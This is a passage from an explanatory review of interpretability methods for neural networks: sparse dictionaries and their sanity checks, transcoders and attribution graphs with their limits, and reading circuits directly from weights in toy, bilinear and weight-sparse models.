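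Researchers already knew that entries change with dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues had found that an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three narrower entries in a larger dictionary, a change called feature splitting. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would capture the same structure as a large one in less detail.

Leask and colleagues tested this on eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They copied single entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The outcome depended largely on the entry's cosine similarity to its closest match in the smaller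 dictionary, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Entries with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the most similar entries in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched entries to the smallest dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. So a small dictionary misses some things altogether, and a researcher who finds no entry for a property can't conclude that the layer doesn't represent it.

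Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller ones, which suggested that the larger dictionaries' entries were combinations of simpler ones. To break them up, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke an "Albert Einstein" entry into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German matters, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

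This is good evidence that many entries are not basic units, which is what the researchers set out to show, but much weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The meta-SAE is a model of a model of the activations, and it accounts for only 55% of the variation in the directions it was trained to reconstruct. Training it for sparsity can also produce parts that GPT-2 doesn't use, as can happen with the first dictionary. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and are unsure whether any exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

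### Random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. They give the model passages that activate an entry, and it writes an explanation. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given passages with some words marked and predicts, from the explanation alone, whether those words activate the entry. A high score means the entry responds to something describable.

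In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on dictionaries trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on dictionaries trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code at the input scored near chance.

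The control helps explain the result. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word consistently, so a dictionary can still pick the word out. The entries for random networks did tend to respond to one or a few specific words. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but the random networks showed no such trend.

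So the dictionaries did differ, but the standard score didn't capture the difference. Heap and colleagues point out that a dictionary for a random network may accurately describe the simple computation that network performs. They also note contrary results. Bricken and colleagues' scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and another group's dictionaries for chess-playing networks were much better when the network was trained. The score can support the claim that an entry responds to recognisable text, but a claim that the network learned the entry needs a comparison with a random network.

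Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

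In the more realistic version, some features were common and many were rare. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries on each input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a similar autoencoder called BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

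TopK found the features when they were equally common, so the other designs' failures in that case were not due to a lack of information in the data. The version with rare features was a harder test, since the rarest appeared only about three times in every million samples. In both versions, good reconstruction was very weak evidence that a dictionary had found the right directions. TopK also does not solve the problem with interpretability scores, because Heap and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

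Korznikov and colleagues then trained three restricted versions of the dictionaries on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. The first fixed the directions at random values, so training could adjust only when each entry became active. The second fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the directions and the activation thresholds. The third started with random directions and let training change them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

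| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "random" dictionaries were only partly random, since every version left part of the dictionary free to learn. The third did especially well on the first two tests, and its similarity limit of 0.8 still let an entry turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting direction. The table shows that a dictionary can pass all four standard tests without being free to find the right directions, so passing them is poor evidence that it found them. Because every version could still learn, the table doesn't show that training a dictionary achieves nothing.

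### From activations to computation

Even a perfect dictionary of a layer's activations wouldn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder is a sparse model that imitates a computation by predicting the output of a block of neurons from its input, again using a few active entries at a time.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built its 2025 work on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, where x(l) is the residual stream at layer l and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of that layer's neurons:

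a(l) = JumpReLU( E(l) · x(l) )

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. E(l) is the encoder for layer l, and D(k→l) is a decoder that carries entries from layer k to the output of layer l. An entry can therefore read from the stream once and contribute to every later block. Training penalises prediction errors in all layers together, and also penalises active entries. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million entries for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

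Replacing all the neuron blocks with the transcoder and leaving the attention heads unchanged produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

Half is too low for explaining individual answers, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They record the difference between each of the transcoder's predictions and the true output, and add it back as a fixed correction. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream at the values recorded in the original model. On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

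A local replacement model can match the original network exactly even when its transcoder computes something different. Suppose someone trains a transcoder to predict s in the four-unit network, using only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). A single entry, 2 · ReLU(b), fits both perfectly, although s equals 2a. On the new input a = 1, b = 0, the transcoder predicts 0 and the true value is 2, so the correction is 2 and supplies the whole answer. On a = b = 1, the correction is zero even though the transcoder depends on the wrong input. Ameisen and colleagues note that real transcoders could likewise have no error on their training data and still compute something different from the original. They hope that training on varied text reduces this risk, but say they can't rule it out.

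### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active entries, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. The strength of the connection from entry s to entry t is

A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

This is a gradient score, of the kind used in attribution patching. Its linear approximation introduces no error here, because the local replacement model is linear between one entry and the next once the attention patterns are fixed. The scores for the connections into an entry add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. These scores are exact only for the local replacement model.

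Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. The researchers then label the remaining nodes and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". The resulting diagram is several steps removed from the original model.

| What the researcher has | Which model it describes | How it compares with the original |
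|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | The original | Identical |
| Cross-layer transcoder | A model fitted to the neuron blocks | Reconstruction error of 11.5% (18-layer model) or 21.7% (Haiku) |
| Replacement model | Original attention, fitted neuron blocks | Same next token on 50% of test prompts (18-layer model) |
| Local replacement model | The same, with corrections for one prompt | Identical on that prompt until someone changes an activation |
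| Attribution graph | A pruned summary of the local replacement model | Depends on what the corrections and the pruning leave out |

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, one path led from "Dallas" to a group of Texas entries, which led to "Austin" together with entries for capitals. Another path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

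Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph included entries for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model picked possible rhymes first and wrote towards one of them. The researchers found entries for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

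### Interventions in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model rather than Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it there. They change an entry's strength and write the resulting difference into the outputs of the original neuron blocks over a range of layers. The later layers then compute as usual, except that the attention patterns stay fixed.

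Suppressing the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but barely affected the entries for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas entries with California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". In the couplet, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding an entry for "green" changed the last word's probabilities, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The California swap is particularly convincing because the graph for Dallas predicted a specific new answer. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before seeing the results, so they could not have redrawn them to fit.

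However, some apparent confirmations are nearly automatic. Suppose the graph shows that entry A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A removes its direction from the stream, and B reads that direction through fixed weights, so B's activation must fall. Ameisen and colleagues say that this direct effect comes "for free" and that only the later effects, on C and on the word, test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

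With the faulty transcoder for the four-unit network, an intervention can change the output and still support a wrong explanation. At a = b = 1, the transcoder's entry for b adds 2 to s. Suppressing the entry in the original network subtracts 2 from s, which makes y zero and seems to confirm that b produces the output, even though changing the input b from 1 to 0 leaves y at 1. Intervening on an entry shows what its output direction can do in the original network, but not that the entry depends on the same information as the original neurons.

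Another difficulty is that the interventions often had to be strong. Setting an entry to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually pushed entries to negative values, which never occur in normal operation. They also tended to try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Some results only partly matched expectations. For "36+59=", suppressing the entries for a number ending in 6 produced 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the entries for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

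Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they compared each entry's influence on another, calculated from the graph, with the effect of ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.72, which makes the graphs a reasonable guide to which entries matter. They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared how their activations changed. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test. The evidence is therefore stronger for short steps than for long chains.

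### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the cases they published are the successful ones. *Circuit Tracing* is unusually specific about the failures.

Many of the graphs' failures arise because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Older work on small transformers had already explained that step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows why it answers with a letter, B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct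 option. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

Error nodes make it hard to trace a model's behavior on unusual inputs. In one test, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for safety work because people who attack models write unusual inputs on purpose.

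The graphs also show only active entries, but an answer sometimes depends on an entry being inactive. Haiku has entries associated with being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these entries would have been active if the name were unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues found the entries by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

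Feature splitting also occurs here. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry that was active on all of them. Entries also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Grouping them by hand avoids this problem but adds a subjective step. Cross-layer entries can also merge steps that the original model performs separately. On a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate entries for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the chain if the original model has one.

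### The case for imperfect tools

Defenders of these methods mostly accept the criticisms and argue that the tools are useful anyway. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to a microscope, which biologists value for what it lets them discover. They present their cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a certain context, without claiming that it operates generally. Leask and colleagues think dictionaries may still be useful even if their entries aren't basic units.

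The existence-proof argument is sound, but only for positive findings. The California swap is evidence about the Dallas prompt whether the method succeeds on a quarter of prompts or on all of them. If an auditor finds no signs of deception in a graph, however, the cause may be a missing entry, an error node, a silent entry or an attention pattern.

Ameisen and colleagues also defend their entries with two scores that rely on language models. By these scores, cross-layer entries were more interpretable than single neurons and improved with size. The scores are weaker evidence than the interventions, because the random-network results show that scores of this general type can be high when there is no learned computation to find.

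Other groups now use the method. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package, builds attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change an entry and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary entries, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Opinion on sparse autoencoders has become more critical, and Korznikov and colleagues cite a series of disappointing results on practical tasks. Like Heap and colleagues, they want future studies to routinely report random baselines.

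Labels need checking too, and addition is one of the few subjects where a complete check is possible. Ameisen and colleagues could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each entry was active. From ordinary text examples, they had thought one entry detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a similar mistake about a refusal entry could easily go unnoticed.

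## Reading mechanisms from the weights

Results from dictionaries, probes and patches depend on which inputs a researcher runs. The weights are the same on every input, so a calculation that uses only the weights also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. It also doesn't need a second model that might learn something the original network didn't. For some parts of a network, such a calculation is exact and complete. But for most of a large language model, nobody knows how to turn the result into something a person can understand.

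### What an attention head's weights determine

An attention head has four matrices of weights. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current token and x_j the stream at an earlier one. Two of the matrices, W_Q and W_K, give the relevance of the earlier token (apart from a constant scaling factor):

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

A function called softmax turns the scores for all the available tokens into attention weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, fix what the head then adds to the stream:

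output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices affect the model only through two products. They call W_Qᵀ W_K the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V the OV circuit, which determines what it copies. The products are safer to interpret than the separate matrices, because offsetting changes to W_Q and W_K can leave every attention score unchanged, so the individual entries of those matrices mean little.

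In a model with one attention layer and no blocks of neurons, the same trick works all the way from tokens to tokens. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into its entry in the stream, and W_U the matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token. Leaving aside word order and the rescaling of the stream, two tables then describe each head:

- **QK table,** W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E: how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token.
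- **OV table,** W_U W_O W_V W_E: how much attending to each earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

These tables can reveal mistakes that the model will make. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table must make "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head also raises the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs by looking through the tables, without needing test sentences.

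The OV table gives the effect of each unit of attention, but the amount of attention depends on the rest of the text. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the entry from "keep" to "mind" is 4. If "keep" has a relevance score of 3 and the two other tokens score 0, softmax gives "keep" 91% of the attention, and the head adds 3.6 to the score of "mind". If one of the other tokens scores 5 instead, "keep" gets only 12%, and the head adds 0.5. The weights determine how both results are calculated, but they don't show which of the two texts the model is more likely to receive.

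Summarising a table raises the problem of naming again. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single measure of whether a head copies, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own score. They used the eigenvalues of the OV table, which are the factors by which it scales certain mixtures of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that a mixture raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads, and inspecting the tables by hand gave the same result.

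"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head copies, but not as proof. For example, a table for two tokens with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. The eigenvalues can be calculated exactly, but concluding from them that the head copies is an interpretation.

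Elhage and colleagues compare understanding one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression. The procedure is fully understood, but nobody can keep all of it in mind, because one OV table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A small entry in one head's table can also be misleading, because another head may already produce the same effect.

### Multiplying out the four-unit network

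The first layer of the four-unit network computes h1 and h2 from a, and h3 and h4 from b. The weights from the hidden units to s are 1, 1, 2 and −2. Multiplying the two layers' weights together gives

weight from a to s = 1·1 + 1·1 = 2

weight from b to s = 2·1 − 2·1 = 0

So s = 2a + 0·b. We can see from the product, without running the network, that h3 and h4 cancel, although ablating h4 alone had suggested the opposite.

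The product is right here only because ReLU changes nothing when the inputs are 0 or 1. Now give h4 a bias, so that h4 = ReLU(b − 0.5). None of the weights has changed, so the product is still 2a + 0·b. But when b is 1, h4 is now only 0.5, and it no longer cancels h3:

| a | b | h3 | h4 | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
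| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The network now outputs 1 if either input is 1. Someone who read only the weights would still say that it copies a.

The calculation has to include the ReLU as well as the bias. Without the ReLU, the bias of −0.5 would pass through the weight of −2 and always add 1 to s, so s would be 2a + 1 and y would always be 1. That is wrong for a = b = 0, where the ReLU holds h4 at zero, but it would be right if b only took values from 0.5 to 1. The same weights, biases and ReLUs therefore compute "a or b" on one set of inputs and "always 1" on another.

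Reading a ReLU network exactly requires working out a separate product of the weights for each combination of active and inactive neurons. This is easy with four neurons, which have at most 16 combinations, but that maximum doubles with each added neuron.

### Three accounts of the same small network

Researchers have published conflicting explanations of one family of networks, even though the networks are small, the task has a complete mathematical theory, and every input can be tried.

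The task is to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and mathematicians call this collection the group S5. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing y and then x. It has one hidden layer, and its score for a candidate answer z is

score(z) = c(z) + Σ_i u_i(z) · ReLU( l_i(x) + r_i(y) )

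Each neuron i is therefore just three lists of 120 numbers, two for the inputs (l and r) and one for the output (u).

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign a matrix ρ(x) to every rearrangement x so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is called a representation. Addition on a clock face is a simple case, in which each number becomes a rotation and adding two numbers means rotating twice. Their algorithm has three steps:

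1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply by the matrix that undoes z and add up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when z is the right answer.

The researchers had several kinds of evidence for these steps. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, and these belonged to two representations, one with 4×4 matrices and one that assigns 1 or −1. The sums predicted by step 3 explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The researchers recovered the 4×4 matrices for xy from the hidden layer almost perfectly. Removing the directions that carried these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing the directions for the separate matrices of x and y had no effect.

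Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying 1s and −1s. They noticed instead that each input list contained only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, the value for y depends only on where y sends the object in place 5, and the value for x depends only on which place x empties into place 1:

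| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for x, if x moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value for y, if y moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values add to zero exactly when the places match, which is when the combined rearrangement takes the object in place 5 to place 1. Their sum therefore shows whether one fact about the answer is true. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the answer. The sets of rearrangements that share a value are called cosets.

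Stander and colleagues checked every neuron in 128 networks against all 156 subgroups of S5, the smaller groups from which cosets are built. In most neurons, the values within a coset were almost identical. Their account also predicts how the network should respond to changes. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the signs of one input list, which stops the values cancelling, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both, which preserves the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards, left accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, a result that the matrix account does not predict.

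They also reinterpreted the earlier evidence by proving that counting the cosets two rearrangements share gives numbers that correlate with the sums in step 3. The output scores would therefore look much the same under either account. I think the matrices recovered from the hidden layer are similarly ambiguous. Recovering them is close to what a linear probe does, and it shows that the answer is available in matrix form, but not that the neurons computed it by multiplying matrices.

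Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLUs multiply 4×4 matrices. Stander and colleagues had not fully explained the output weights, and many choices of values would cancel in the right places without making the network accurate.

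The account of Wu and colleagues starts from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each 4×4 matrix merely swaps these five vectors around. Every neuron belongs to a pair of the vectors, b and b′, and its three lists are

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,  r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where a is a fixed vector that all 25 pairs share. Since ρ(x) can only turn b into one of five vectors, l(x) has at most five values, which accounts for the cosets. The lists are also combinations of matrix entries, which accounts for the representations.

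The formulas also explain the final scores. The sum over all 25 pairs for a candidate z depends only on how z differs from the right answer. Each pair of different vectors adds a positive amount or nothing to the right answer's total, but some of these pairs line up and subtract from a wrong answer's total. Pairs of identical vectors contribute nothing in either case, so the right answer gets the highest score.

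This account also explains a puzzle in the first paper, where networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by testing whether each could help prove a minimum accuracy from the weights faster than running every input. For all 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0%. Their own explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. In many of those, the vector a varied between pairs or some pairs were missing, so the researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks.

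A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, because someone might find a better way to turn the account into a proof. A result from Wu and colleagues weakens the case for it more. They repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. The original interventions therefore supported a family of explanations that includes the coset account, rather than that account in particular.

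*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks trained on clock addition use approximate versions of cosets. The proposal relies on the finding that networks trained on rearrangements learn cosets, and it would give one description for both tasks. That finding holds for individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues called a different part of the explanation incomplete.

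In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) approached the problem through training. They proved that in a similar network trained on every pair of inputs, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (one that doesn't break down into smaller ones), together with its mirror image where that is different. The coefficients also take an especially simple form, which for S5 is the aᵀρ(x)b that Wu and colleagues found. But the theorem applies to neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, and it does not establish that the vectors form a small set that the matrices swap around. It explains why neurons specialise, but not how neurons in a ReLU network for S5 combine.

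The third account is the best of the three because it gives formulas for all the lists and derives the scores from them. It took three teams to produce such an account, even though the network has only about 128 hidden neurons and every team could read all the weights from the start.

### Layers without a bend

ReLU and similar functions are what make blocks of neurons hard to read, so some researchers have tried replacing them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together:

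unit = (w·x)(v·x)

Any output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A single table, the interaction matrix Q, holds the strength of every pair, and the output is xᵀQx. Standard linear algebra splits Q into perpendicular directions v_i (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ_i:

output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

This is exact for every input, and calculating it takes no data. For example, a unit whose two weighted sums are both a − b computes (a − b)², which is XOR when a and b are 0 or 1. Its interaction matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with one nonzero strength, 2, along the direction (1, −1)/√2. A different layer that computes a², ab and b² in three separate units and adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1 would have the same interaction matrix, so the result doesn't depend on how the network divides the computation among hidden units.

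In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a few of the 512 strengths for each digit were large. Keeping only a handful of directions reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of the main directions looked like strokes of the digit, and they were similar across training runs. In networks trained without added noise, some directions concentrated on odd pixels at the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting without any test images.

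The researchers also tried a puzzle from an interpretability competition, in which an image classifier had a secret rule. The classifier answered "true" for images that resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive strength in its weights, whose direction was the secret picture. The method doesn't apply to the competition's original network, which had an ordinary architecture.

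Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers in language models and almost as well as SwiGLU, a popular design in current models. Bilinear layers matched SwiGLU with equal training time and did slightly worse with equal data.

An exact decomposition may still fail to find a network's features, because the directions it produces are always perpendicular. The earlier example of superposition had three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If an output is the sum of their squared readings, it equals 1.5 times the squared length of the input. Two perpendicular features with strengths of 1.5 would give the same output, so the interaction matrix for that output can't show which features the network has, or even how many.

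For language models, Pearce and colleagues used the weights to calculate how a layer combines features from sparse dictionaries. They found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted word after "not". This method shows how the layer produces its features, whereas dictionaries alone only identify which features are active. But the dictionaries come from recorded activations, so the explanation no longer depends only on the weights.

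### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code, keeping the ordinary transformer design but removing most of its connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many units.

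The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they replaced everything else in the model with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

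One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

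The first neuron feeds the head's QK circuit and the second feeds its OV circuit. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any examples of the task.

Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about the other two circuits they examined. One determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second detects whether the average is high enough. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the diagram leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples.

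They used the bracket circuit to predict failures, which is better evidence than its small size. The circuit relies on an average that shrinks as the text gets longer, so it should treat a long nested list as a flat one, and the full model does use too few brackets on such lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model use too many, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on the long lists, so they may work in a similar way.

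The researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They found each circuit by running the model on a task and deleting the parts it didn't need for that task. Once they had found the circuits this way, they could easily read them from the weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 follow-up, looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. The comparison included one of Gao and colleagues' coding models and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. A weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds on one kind of text may not hold on another.

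### The cost of sparsity and the bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

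They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained a new sparse model to match the ordinary model, along with "bridges", small learned maps that translate activations between the two models before each sublayer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to keep predictions close to the ordinary model's when a run starts in one model and switches through a bridge to the other.

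They then changed a readable signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model. Switching the signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, changing a signal for lines that should end in a colon worked less well.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a replacement model, so the ordinary model may not compute the signal the way the sparse one does.

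### Why weight reading stalls in large ordinary models

The number of calculations grows quickly even without blocks of neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from an input token to the output. Each route has its own table of 2.5 billion entries. Most routes presumably matter very little, but which ones matter depends on the attention patterns, which change with the text.

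The blocks of neurons are harder to read from the weights. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. A nonlinearity such as ReLU means that no single product of weights holds for all inputs, as the bias of −0.5 showed in a network with four hidden units.

Superposition adds connections that serve no function. With three features 120 degrees apart, a neuron that reads the first feature also has a weight of −0.5 from each of the others. In a table of weights between features, these entries look the same as inhibition that serves a function. They are harmless if the features never occur together, but they matter a great deal if the features often do. The table doesn't show how often features occur together, so a reader can't tell from it which is the case.

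Gao and colleagues note that the weights between entries in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders are so noisy that researchers have to build a separate graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. They also concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, even a perfectly sparse model would have enormous circuits.

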